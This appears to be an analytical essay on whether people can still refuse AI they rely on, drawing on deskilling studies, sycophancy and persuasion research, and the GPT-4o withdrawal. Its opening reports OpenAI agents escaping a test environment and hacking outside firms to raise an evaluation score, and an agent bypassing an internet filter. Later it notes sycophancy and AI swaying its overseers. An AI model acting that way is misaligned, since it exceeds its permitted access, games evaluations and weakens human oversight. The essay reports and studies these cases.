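A week later OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 28 July employees of leading AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). More than 1,200 had signed by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI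 workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist.

The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools for slowing automated AI research, in case people needed them. This was a narrower request than the call to slow down that some headlines described. They said that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signers were in the same trap as the two grocers, and they were asking for a way out. OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that in late November OpenAI proposed a yardstick for pacing, based on how well models predict text during their initial training.

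OpenAI also stopped some of its own work. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in July that the Hugging Face breach had forced a pause in training. On 18 August the company announced that it had paused the training that prepares its latest models for release for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). On 20 September an agent in training got past an internet filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that month that OpenAI was pausing all other training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models (*OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*). By mid-November the company had released two newer models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195*.

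These pauses count against the strongest version of the argument from competition, because a leading company stopped some of its work without waiting for its rivals. But a firm can fall behind for a few weeks much more easily than it can give up a technology for good.

The campaign also met resistance, much as Jedlička would predict. In October, Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #189* described growing public criticism of the AI companies and accused the campaign's opponents of attacking AI safety groups personally to turn people against them. Mowshowitz supports the campaign, so his account of its opponents' motives needs some caution. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow as Meta Chief Warns* reports that in November Representative Yassamin Ansari called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

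### Fear of AI and refusal of useful AI

Most of this opposition was directed at AI that had frightened people. The July statement came a week after OpenAI disclosed the hacking, and OpenAI's later pauses followed security failures. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* traces September's public alarm to Jacob Coxon, a young researcher who left Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". None of these people had to give up a system that was serving them well. A pause in training mostly delays products that customers do not have yet, and a voter who opposes a new data centre can go on using a chatbot.

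In surveys that Jedlička cites, the public is divided over AI's effect on jobs and how far to trust it. These surveys cannot establish whether people would resist AI that seems beneficial, because someone may be worried about AI in general and still unwilling to give up the system she uses at work. It would be more useful to ask people who like a particular system whether they would support a limit on it, and what they would give up to have one.

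Workplace disputes are closer to a real test. Jedlička mentions the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. The agreement that ended the strike lets writers use AI with the studio's consent but forbids studios to require it. By acting together, the writers protected each member's right to refuse a tool that some of them might find useful. In Germany, elected works councils have a say over some new workplace technology. The head of the logistics company Flexport said in 2026 that a large European firm had told him it could not use AI because of works councils. This account is second-hand, and the firm may have had other reasons. In both cases workers also had jobs or working conditions to defend, so they may not have seen AI as a benefit. The Pentagon's order to stop using Claude is a more direct test, because it required an institution to give up a system it was already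 using.

Opposition that begins in fear can still be useful later. A regulator set up after a hacking scandal could go on to require clinicians to practice their skills without AI, and a company that has learned to pause training safely may find the next pause easier. But this opposition depends on incidents. If engineers make AI safer, there will be fewer incidents, and the public may lose interest just as people come to depend on AI more.

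### Three questions that divide the views

Everyone in this debate accepts that AI will change how people work and that some people will object. They disagree about whether those people will still be able to act on their objections, which depends on three questions.

1. **Does using AI weaken the judgement that people need to refuse it?** Krook and Margondai and colleagues expect it to. Narayanan's crane operators have to keep enough understanding to know when the machine is wrong, and Jedlička's protesters have to see what they are losing.

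2. **Can people give up a system they value?** Jedlička's history shows that people fight machines that threaten their living. Attachment, habit and competition may be harder to overcome when the machine has been good to them.

3. **Can safeguards keep refusal affordable?** If practice without AI, tested fallbacks and rules that bind every competitor can hold down the withdrawal cost, people may be able to depend on AI for years and still stop using it. If such measures cost too much or lapse while everything is going well, people may notice the problem in time and still be unable to do much about it.

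## Whether using AI weakens the judgement needed to refuse it

A doctor's judgement can fail once, if she is tired and signs a wrong report, or fade over years until she no longer recognises a wrong report. Krook and Margondai et al. expect judgement to fade with AI use. Researchers have mostly measured things that are easier to observe, such as how people use an AI assistant within one conversation or how well they work just after losing its help.

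### What people hand over to Claude

*Who's in Charge?*, published in January 2026 by Sharma, McCain and colleagues, analyses about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week of December 2025. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, which has a reason to find few problems in its product, and Anthropic's own models rated the conversations. The other two authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, work elsewhere, but they helped Kulveit write the paper on gradual disempowerment and so have a reason to find the danger they had predicted. Outsiders cannot check the ratings, because the conversations are private, but the team published its rating instructions so that others can try them on other assistants.

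The study defines a person as *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements don't reflect her own values, or her actions don't fit those values. In one example, someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI might convince her that the forest is only scrubland. It might lead her to rank economic growth above wildlife when that isn't what she believes. Or she might be short of time and let it draft a public comment that misstates her position.

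A transcript rarely reveals someone's real values, so the team mostly rated *potential*, meaning how likely a conversation was to distort the user's beliefs, judgements or actions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, first discarded conversations with little bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the potential in each of the remaining conversations, about 110,000, as none, mild, moderate or severe. For example, a conversation had severe potential for distorted beliefs if Claude confirmed a delusion, and severe potential for distorted value judgements if the user systematically left moral questions to Claude.

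To check the ratings, a person labelled 50 conversations on seven scales. Opus gave the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. That is good agreement for a subjective task, but on a four-level scale, an error of one level can mean rating a moderate case as severe. Since severe cases are rare, a few such errors could change the count considerably. In a separate test, the first filter removed about 12% of the conversations that Opus would have rated moderate or severe.

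Severe cases were uncommon. According to Anthropic's summary of the research, about 1 in 1,300 conversations had severe potential for distorted beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for distorted value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for distorted actions. Mild cases were much more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each type. At these rates, an assistant that held 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorted beliefs.

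About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with under 1% of those about software. In the survey by Seabrooke, Krook and colleagues, people said they would not rely on a chatbot for legal advice about divorce. But some of Claude's users asked it whether their partner was manipulative and whether they should leave, and seemed to accept the answers.

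The team also looked for signs of actual harm. In about 1 in 2,100 conversations, a user appeared to have adopted a false belief, and some of these users had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. In about 1 in 5,600, a user had done something that seemed to conflict with their own values. Typically, they had sent a message Claude drafted and later regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, because someone who regrets a message has little reason to go back and tell Claude.

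Claude seldom pushed these users into anything. They asked it what to do, whether they were in the wrong and what to write, and they rarely objected to the answer. Severe cases were more likely among people who were in distress, attached to the assistant or dependent on it. Such attachment drew public attention when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o.

Users who rated conversations with a thumbs up or thumbs down approved of those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential more often than average. Their approval fell below average when they seemed to have acted on Claude's scripts or moral verdicts, but it stayed above average when they had adopted a false belief and acted on it. This makes it harder to rely on experience to restore judgement. Someone who regrets sending a message Claude scripted may be more careful next time, but someone who still believes in a conspiracy theory thinks Claude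 helped her.

The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025. The rise also appeared within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards those subjects cannot fully explain it. It began at about the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it continued gradually over several months. Sharma and colleagues do not claim to know the cause. The sample includes only users who chose to give feedback, and they may have stopped reporting simple mistakes as models made fewer of them, which would have made the troubling conversations a larger share of the sample.

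The study's definition of disempowerment limits what it can show about lost judgement. The definition covers what happens to a person in a given situation and leaves out whether she could have done better. Sharma and colleagues say that someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is not disempowered, because she still sees the world accurately and acts on her values. By the same definition, a doctor who could no longer read a scan would count as empowered as long as the program's readings were right. The team also saw each conversation separately, so it could not tell whether a user who asked Claude to settle one quarrel became less able to settle the next.

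### What doctors can do when the AI is off

The best evidence about professional skill comes from colonoscopies, in which doctors pass a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which she finds at least one adenoma.

Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced such software and published the results in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in August 2025. They looked only at colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors had performed without AI. The doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) in the three months before the software arrived, and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) in the three months after. At those rates, they would find adenomas in about 60 fewer patients per 1,000 unaided examinations. *Augmentation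 or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes the study in detail.

Marcin Romańczyk, who helped conduct the study, was surprised by the result and suspected that over-reliance was partly to blame, according to Fortune (2025). But the researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so the patients may have differed between periods, or something else may have changed at the centres. Each period also lasted only three months. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the decline. The 95% confidence interval for the decline runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so even if AI was the cause, the loss could be small or very serious.

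A later Norwegian trial did not find this loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies at three clinics. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp (a growth that may or may not be an adenoma) of 5 millimetres or more. They classed doctors who had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial as experienced.

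| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI, but they kept almost none of that gain afterwards once the analysis took account of who did the examinations. Without that adjustment, they appeared to keep over half of it, because the three who had found the fewest polyps at the start did very few examinations in the last phase, which raised the group's average. Pedersen and colleagues had expected the doctors to learn from the software and keep the improvement, but found neither lasting learning nor lasting loss. Six doctors did worse after AI than before, five did better and two stayed about the same.

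The two studies may both be right, because they tested doctors at different times. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may therefore wear off once the AI has gone. If so, a sudden outage would be more dangerous for a clinic than a planned withdrawal. In the worked example of the faulty scan-reading program, the doctors would also regain their skills sooner than the two years of retraining assumed there.

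The software also made no measurable difference to the experienced Norwegian doctors while they were using it. Some may have paid little attention to it, which would give them no reason to lose skill because of it. The trial doesn't rule out a moderate loss either. For experienced doctors, its margin of error allows a fall from 28% to about 23%. Among the less experienced, three doctors did only 56 examinations between them in the last phase, far too few to detect a small change.

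Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors' unaided detection did not decline after their hospital introduced AI. Those who had been good at finding adenomas even improved faster. But doctors tend to improve with experience over three years anyway, which could have hidden a loss caused by AI.

### Experiments on unaided work

Randomised experiments can separate the effect of AI from ordinary changes over time, though the best recent ones use much simpler tasks than colonoscopy. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three of them and is the source of Chin and colleagues' figures on fraction problems.

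Each experiment lasted about 15 minutes. The researchers recruited Americans online and gave some of them GPT-5 in a sidebar while they practised. They then removed it without warning and gave everyone the same three problems. Participants could skip any problem. Because their pay did not depend on their answers and wrong answers carried no penalty, the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

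| | People in the final sample | Solved after using AI | Solved with no AI earlier | Skipped after using AI | Skipped with no AI earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment found the largest gap for fractions, but it had a flaw. To screen out people who couldn't do basic fractions, the researchers dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. People in the AI group could pass by copying GPT-5's answers, even if they were bad at fractions. As a result, the researchers dropped 26% of the people without AI but only 3% of those with it, which left more weak students in the AI group. In the second experiment, they tested everyone before the AI appeared, so its 6-point gap is a better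 estimate for fractions than the first experiment's 17-point gap. The difference in skipping in the second experiment was too small to distinguish from chance.

How participants used the AI also seemed to matter. In the second experiment, 61% of those given AI said they had mainly used it to get answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who had never had AI, and those who had access but did not use it solved 89%. Liu and colleagues point out that people chose how to use the AI, so these comparisons do not establish cause. The 37 people who ignored it may have liked fractions. The groups had scored about equally on the pretest, but it contained only three easy problems and could well have missed differences in ability.

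Part of the gap may also come from practice the AI users missed rather than skill they lost, because the other group had worked through eleven fractions by hand just before the final problems. Missing that practice would still be bad for a student, who needs it, but less worrying for an accountant who learned fractions thirty years ago and has become a little slow.

Skipping matters to the will to refuse because someone who gives up quickly when working alone has more reason to keep the AI. Liu and colleagues suggest two explanations for it. After watching an AI finish a problem in seconds, a person may feel that doing it by hand takes too long. A person who always gets help also never finds out how much she can do alone. Both could lead her to hand over more work, which would strengthen the effect. But the experiments did not test either explanation, and people who had just lost a helpful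 tool may have skipped simply because they were annoyed.

Longer studies come from schools and universities. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) summarises a trial by Bastani and colleagues in which about 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics with or without GPT-4. Students with GPT-4 scored 48% higher in practice than those without it, but 17% lower in a later exam where no one could use it. Liu and colleagues also cite a randomised trial by Barcaui (2025), who found a lasting drop in performance among undergraduates who had used AI for coursework.

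*Faster Completion, Less Learning* covers millions of answers on a commercial mathematics platform over nearly three years after ChatGPT appeared. It compares problems that were easier to hand to an AI with problems that were harder to hand over, and supervised work with unsupervised work. It concludes that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on problems and how much they learned from them. Nobody assigned these students to use AI, so the evidence that AI caused the effect is weaker than in a trial, but the study shows a similar pattern in ordinary schoolwork over a much longer period.

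An AI's design can reduce the harm. Bastani and colleagues also tested a tutor that guided students instead of giving them unrestricted help, and Liu and colleagues report that this partly prevented the later drop in performance. The results for people who asked for hints also support this. But a tutor that withholds answers has to compete with one that gives them, and most participants who had a choice asked for the answer. Liu and colleagues doubt that features like these will be enough while AI companies design their assistants mainly to satisfy users in the short term.

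People can also learn from exposure to a strong AI. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that people have become better at board games since AI surpassed the best human players. A player gets practice if she studies the AI's moves and then plays her own game, but not if she copies its moves into a match. The clinic's doctors could learn from their program in the same way if they read each scan before looking at the program's markings.

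### Flattery and deference

None of these experiments on unaided work tested whether people could recognise bad advice. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5 the correct solution to every problem, so their participants had no reason to reject its answers. The colonoscopy studies counted what doctors found without AI, which is a related but different skill from noticing what a program has missed.

Deference, or following an AI's judgement in place of one's own, is hard to measure because it is often sensible. Suppose the clinic's program reads 90 of every 100 scans correctly and a doctor working alone reads 80 correctly. If she always follows the program, she gets 90 right. If she instead catches five of its ten mistakes but wrongly overrules it on eight other scans, she gets 87 right. Judged by accuracy alone, she should always follow the program, even though she might notice when it develops a fault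 if she kept using her own judgement.

A high rate of agreement with an AI that is usually right proves little, so researchers need to count how often people follow its wrong answers. A test could include deliberate errors, some of which the person would have caught without help. If she missed those only when the AI had suggested the wrong answer, the AI would have weakened her judgement on that occasion. Repeating the test over several years would show whether the weakness grew.

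Personal advice is a harder case because there is often no correct answer to compare it with. *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being* is a 2025 randomised study by Luettgau and colleagues. Sharma and colleagues report that neither this study nor another randomised study, by Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues, found a clear long-term benefit to well-being or psychosocial health from sustained use of AI. If people followed the advice and were no better off, they gave it more weight than it deserved. This raises concern about their judgement, but it does not prove that they had become less able to ignore the advice.

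Flattery makes bad advice easier to accept. Developers call an assistant *sycophantic* if it puts agreeing with users or pleasing them ahead of telling them the truth. In the Claude study, sycophancy was the most common way a conversation could distort someone's beliefs. The false claim usually came from the user, who then built on Claude's enthusiastic agreement. Sharma and colleagues also cite experiments by Cheng and colleagues, in which people who discussed a real quarrel with a sycophantic AI became less willing to make up with the other person.

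An assistant that always agrees can make it harder for a user to refuse AI, because people often discover that they are wrong when somebody objects, and a user who takes every doubt to a flattering assistant will hear fewer objections. She may also mistake the assistant's agreement for an independent second opinion when it has only repeated her own. Cheng and colleagues' findings on quarrels suggest that she could then become less willing to listen to the people who still disagree with her, although their study did not cover doubts about AI itself.

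Training could make this worse, because developers partly train assistants on which answers people prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a program that scores answers so that training can favour the better ones. They wrote 360 prompts that invited Claude to take over a user's judgement, generated 32 answers to each and used the preference model to select among them. The selected answers were disempowering about as often as randomly selected ones. Training with this model would therefore neither have made the problem much worse nor solved it. The prompts were artificial, and the team admits that its method of grading answers was inconsistent.

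By Anthropic's own account, its newer models flatter users less, but it says that reducing flattery would not be enough because users often ask the assistant to decide for them. An honest assistant could answer "you should leave him" and be right, but there is still the question of whether it should answer at all or ask what the user wants from the relationship. Tests such as HumanAgencyBench try to make this question measurable. The answer need not be the same for every user. Sharma and colleagues do not regard deference as harmful in itself, and they think that someone in immediate danger needs help more than encouragement to think for herself.

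### How well AI can argue

Even someone who has kept her skills and distrusts flattery may change her mind in an argument. Hackenburg and colleagues compared how well AI and human experts persuade people, in four experiments with 6,923 participants and almost 19,000 text conversations. Several of the team work at the UK government's AI Security Institute.

In the first experiment, people rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes and rated it again. Some talked to an AI instructed to persuade them with information, and others talked to a person. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had helped choose the issues and had been paid for about eight hours of preparation. The best persuaders could win £1,000.

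The debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points more than a neutral chat about another topic did, and the AI raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to humans, depending on the group of persuaders. In a later experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations for Save the Children.

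Hackenburg and colleagues then tried to help the debaters catch up with the AI. Over two four-hour sessions, 43 of them practised against it, reviewed their old conversations and saw what it would have written in their place. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made 54% more factual claims, but they were not significantly more persuasive. People may learn less about arguing from a stronger AI than they have learned about board games.

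Limiting the AI to human speed and length was more effective. Without the limit, the AI produced nearly 300 words almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write replies of around 54 words. With it, the AI did no better than the coached debaters. Its advantage seems to come mostly from how much information it can supply, which no reader could check in the time available. Such a limit would help people keep up, but the limited AI was still as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world.

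People ought to change their minds when they hear good evidence, so being persuaded by an AI is not necessarily a failure of judgement. To show that AI weakens judgement, researchers would have to show that it can make people accept a false claim about as easily as a true one, or that people stop checking its claims. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and 7.0 points among those who knew less. If the difference is due to what they knew, then knowledge offers some protection, and deskilling would remove part of it.

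These experiments also did not ask anyone to give up an AI system, but they suggest what could happen if a clinic's managers were considering giving one up and consulted the system itself. It could write a long, well-informed case for keeping it much faster than a sceptical doctor could write the case against. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that an AI with harmful goals could influence the people responsible for checking it. A supplier could get a similar result from a harmless AI by instructing it to defend the contract. The doctor would have a better chance in a face-to-face meeting, because the AI's advantage depends on exchanging text quickly.

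### What a lasting loss would require

The experiments show that people can do worse at a particular task soon after losing an AI's help, and that an AI can change many people's minds in a short conversation. Krook, and Margondai and colleagues, need stronger evidence that using AI weakens people's ability to recognise when they should refuse it, and that this loss continues after they stop using it.

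The evidence on whether the loss lasts is thin and mixed. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately and do not know whether the effect would have lasted until the next day. Barcaui's undergraduates did worse for longer, but they were learning something new. The Norwegian doctors, who already had the skill, seem mostly to have kept it. A reasonable guess is that AI does more lasting harm to people still learning a skill than to people who are out of practice.

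People might also keep the ability to tell when to refuse an AI system after their skill at the work declines. A retired radiologist may be too slow to run a clinic but still see at a glance that a program is missing tumours. The clinic would then know when to stop using the program and would mainly need enough people to take over.

Researchers could find out whether judgement outlasts skill by adding to the long-term test that Margondai and colleagues propose. Besides working alone at intervals, the doctors would read some scans with a program that the researchers knew to be faulty. The researchers could also tell the doctors how often the program was failing and ask whether they would stop using it. Working alone would test whether the doctors had the means to refuse the program, the faulty program would test their judgement, and the question would test their will.

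The test would need to include people who had used AI from the start of their training. The Polish doctors had learned to find adenomas before their centres introduced the software, and the Norwegian doctors had each done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial began. The clinic's younger doctors trained with the program, so researchers could not measure how they performed before using it and would have to compare them with trainees who had learned without it.

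## What happened when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI removed GPT-4o, which had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. Many users had used it for over a year, whereas people in the experiments on unaided work lost a tool they had used for a few minutes. Some users protested, and OpenAI restored the model for paying customers within days, but six months later it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT permanently. Researchers have since studied what the protesters wrote, which gives some evidence on whether people can give up an AI system they value.

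### Removal, return and retirement

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. It gave users no transition period, according to the release notes quoted in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025). GPT-4o and seven other models disappeared from a customer's account as soon as the account received GPT-5, and old conversations reopened in the new model.

Many users complained on Reddit and the social network X under the hashtag #Keep4o. Some had used GPT-4o for work, while others had a more personal attachment to it. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose writer credited the model with helping them through anxiety and depression. On 8 August OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to restore GPT-4o for subscribers to the $20-a-month Plus plan and to watch how many people used it before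 deciding how long to keep it. By 12 August all paying users had it back, but free users did not regain it. Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal and admitted that suddenly removing models people relied on for their work had been a mistake.

Paying users could now select GPT-4o, but they did not always get it. In September OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT might switch to another model when a conversation became sensitive or emotional, whichever model the user had picked. Someone who paid for GPT-4o because it comforted her could therefore get a different model when she was upset.

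On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it had brought the model back because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. According to OpenAI, newer models now supported creative work better and let users adjust how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT sounded. The company added that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that retiring it would let the company concentrate on the models most people used.

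*Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) estimates that the 0.1% of users who chose GPT-4o amounted to about 100,000 people. The percentage probably understates GPT-4o's popularity among people who could choose it, because it counts free users, who could not. If one ChatGPT user in twenty paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with a choice, which is still a small minority.

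OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement fifteen days in advance, which was hardly "plenty of notice", although users had known since August that the reprieve might be temporary. Platformer had argued that people deserved at least several months to switch models. OpenAI later gave 90 days' notice before retiring o3, another old model, and 30 days' notice before retiring GPT-4.5, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

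Bereaved families had also sued OpenAI in 2025, alleging that conversations with ChatGPT had contributed to suicides. The retirement announcement does not mention these allegations or give safety as a reason. But OpenAI had already acknowledged, in a post that Willison quotes, that GPT-4o sometimes "fell short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency". In November 2025 a member of its technical staff posting as "roon" called GPT-4o insufficiently aligned and hoped it would die soon. It is unclear how much the lawsuits or safety concerns influenced the company's decision.

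Some users could still access GPT-4o after its retirement. Business and education customers could use it in their own customised chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Software developers could use it through OpenAI's API, a paid service that connects other programs to the company's models, and some protesters used the API to build replacements for the chatbot they had lost. However, OpenAI removed the version closest to the one in ChatGPT from the API on 17 February. In August 2026, the newest dated version there was from November 2024. People who had built their own chatbots on the API still depended on OpenAI to keep it running.

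### What the protesters wrote

Huiqian Lai of Syracuse University studied the first wave of protest in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*. She collected 1,482 English posts with the #Keep4o hashtag from 381 accounts on X, all published between 6 and 14 August 2025. Two researchers read every post. They found signs of emotional attachment in about 27% of the posts and of dependence on GPT-4o for work in about 13%, with 6% showing both.

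Some of the attached users had given their chatbot a name and believed it could not survive a change of model. One wrote of a companion called Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." When an earlier companion app, Soulmate, shut down, some of its users tried to recreate their companions on other services. Lai found few such stories among the #Keep4o posts. She draws on the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between exit (leaving a service that has got worse) and voice (staying and complaining). People who thought their companion existed only inside GPT-4o had no useful exit, so they complained.

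Lai also tested whether losing the choice of model had turned private disappointment into a campaign about rights. Posts that mentioned lost choice at all used the language of rights 28% of the time, compared with 15% for other posts. Among the 31 posts that used strongly coercive words such as "forced", 52% did. Posts about lost choice were not clearly more likely to express grief or betrayal. Reactance theory predicts this pattern when people lose a freedom.

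However, the link is partly a product of the method. The study counted talk of choice and consent as rights language, and people who complain that they had no choice are likely to talk about both. The 52% is only 16 posts, and Lai treats it as suggestive.

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), a much larger study, followed the campaign through to the final retirement, using 61,846 original posts by 6,270 accounts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026. Posting peaked around the retirement in February, so six months of restored access had not reconciled the most committed users to losing the model.

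About 40% of the posts that Wu could interpret gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o. Of these, 37% cited trust or an ongoing relationship, 31% the way the model talked or the quality of its answers, 29% users' rights, and 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement. A post could count towards two of these reasons. Of the posts that made specific demands, 46% asked OpenAI to explain itself and take responsibility, 42% asked for access to GPT-4o, and barely 1% asked for compensation or a similar remedy.

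Wu sorted the posts with GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o. The checks on this sorting are unfinished and so far cover only the reasons in a sample of 200 posts, on which a human coder and several AI models agreed moderately well. The broad pattern is therefore more reliable than the exact percentages.

Both studies describe people who chose to join a campaign, so they cannot establish how common attachment was among GPT-4o's users. Someone who tried GPT-5, liked it and forgot about GPT-4o had no reason to post under #Keep4o. The accounts in Wu's collection averaged almost ten posts each, and even if they all belonged to daily GPT-4o users, they would make up only about 6% of the 100,000 that Quiroz-Gutierrez estimates.

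### Whether the newer models were less empathetic

Many protesters described the newer models as cold. Keeman and Keeman tested this complaint in *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), using 14 scripted conversations about topics like grief, panic attacks and loneliness. They ran each script five times with GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, which produced 2,100 replies. An AI judge scored the replies from 1 to 10 on six qualities, three of which appear below.

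| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were small enough to be due to chance. The newer models were better at recognising that someone was in danger but more willing to give advice best left to a professional. Keeman and Keeman were most concerned by the result from a conversation with a 17-year-old who had a history of self-harm. GPT-4o's score for recognising the crisis fell to 3.6 early in that conversation, while GPT-5-mini's never dropped below 7.8.

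These results do not show that the protesters imagined the change. All three models scored close to 9 for empathy, which left little room for a difference to appear. The test used GPT-5-mini, a small model, rather than the full GPT-5 or GPT-5.2 that replaced GPT-4o for paying users. It also used short scripts with no memory of earlier chats, whereas the protesters missed a companion they had talked to for months. No human rated the replies, and Michael Keeman founded the company that makes the AI judge. The protesters may have been right that GPT-4o was more pleasant to talk to, even if they were wrong to call the difference empathy.

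Keeman and Keeman suggest that GPT-4o's replies varied more, so people remembered its occasional brilliant ones. But o4-mini inspired no comparable campaign, even though its empathy scores varied more than GPT-4o's. The Keemans answer that few people used o4-mini for personal conversation, which is plausible but untested.

The result for crisis recognition matters more for people's ability to refuse an AI system. A person in distress will find it hard to notice that a chatbot has missed the signs of a crisis, so she may keep trusting it. GPT-4o seemed beneficial, but its users' satisfaction was poor evidence of how it would respond in an emergency.

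### Whether attachment shields a system from change

A company or regulator may find it hard to change a model that users are attached to, even when it is unsafe. *The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) argues that the time to intervene is limited and runs out as attachment spreads. Naito analysed 150 posts from the first 48 hours after GPT-4o's removal and found attachment in 78% of the Japanese ones and 38% of the English ones. He attributes the gap to a Japanese tendency to see oneself in terms of relationships, and concludes that some populations may resist changes to AI sooner than others.

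The English posts included more jokes and more posts that Naito could not classify. Leaving these out raises the shares to 91% and 56%, so the gap does not depend on them. But over 90% of the sample came from X, and the people who discuss ChatGPT there may differ between the two languages for reasons unrelated to culture. Naito also infers that the window for intervention is closing, but two days of posts are not enough to tell whether intervention becomes harder over time.

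Later events are a better test, and they give his view mixed support because users' attachment delayed the withdrawal but did not prevent it. Attached users helped make OpenAI reverse its decision within a day, and the model stayed available for another six months. But OpenAI began switching emotional conversations to other models while those users were still protesting, and it later retired GPT-4o even though the campaign was then at its busiest. By then OpenAI had moved almost everyone to newer models, so it had to disappoint far fewer people than in August. No regulator ordered any of these changes, so the case does not show whether a government could have made them against OpenAI's wishes.

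### Dependence or a defence of choice

One way to read the protest is that these users had become unable to give up GPT-4o. Hendrycks expected people to resist losing AI companions they relied on, and some of GPT-4o's users campaigned for a model OpenAI had publicly criticised. The reasons they gave most often were trust and relationships. Only 2% of the posts in Wu's study were mainly about finding an alternative.

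However, grieving for something does not prove that a person cannot do without it. People grieve when a close friend moves abroad, but most manage. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, expected that healthy users might be fine without their favourite chatbot, while those who had relied on it for support might mourn it like a friend. None of the studies followed users after February 2026 to see how many recovered, moved to a rival's chatbot or got worse. Nobody tested whether these users met Margondai and colleagues' conditions for preference inversion, such as being unable to manage unaided.

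The other reading is that people were defending a right to choose against a company that had ignored them. Wu's figures support this too. About 62% of the posts that appealed to users' rights gave no other reason or added only a broader one about ethics or the public good. These posts did not argue from a relationship with GPT-4o or the quality of its answers. But Wu points out that a stated reason may not be the real motive. Someone who misses a chatbot may expect strangers to take her more seriously if she writes about consent.

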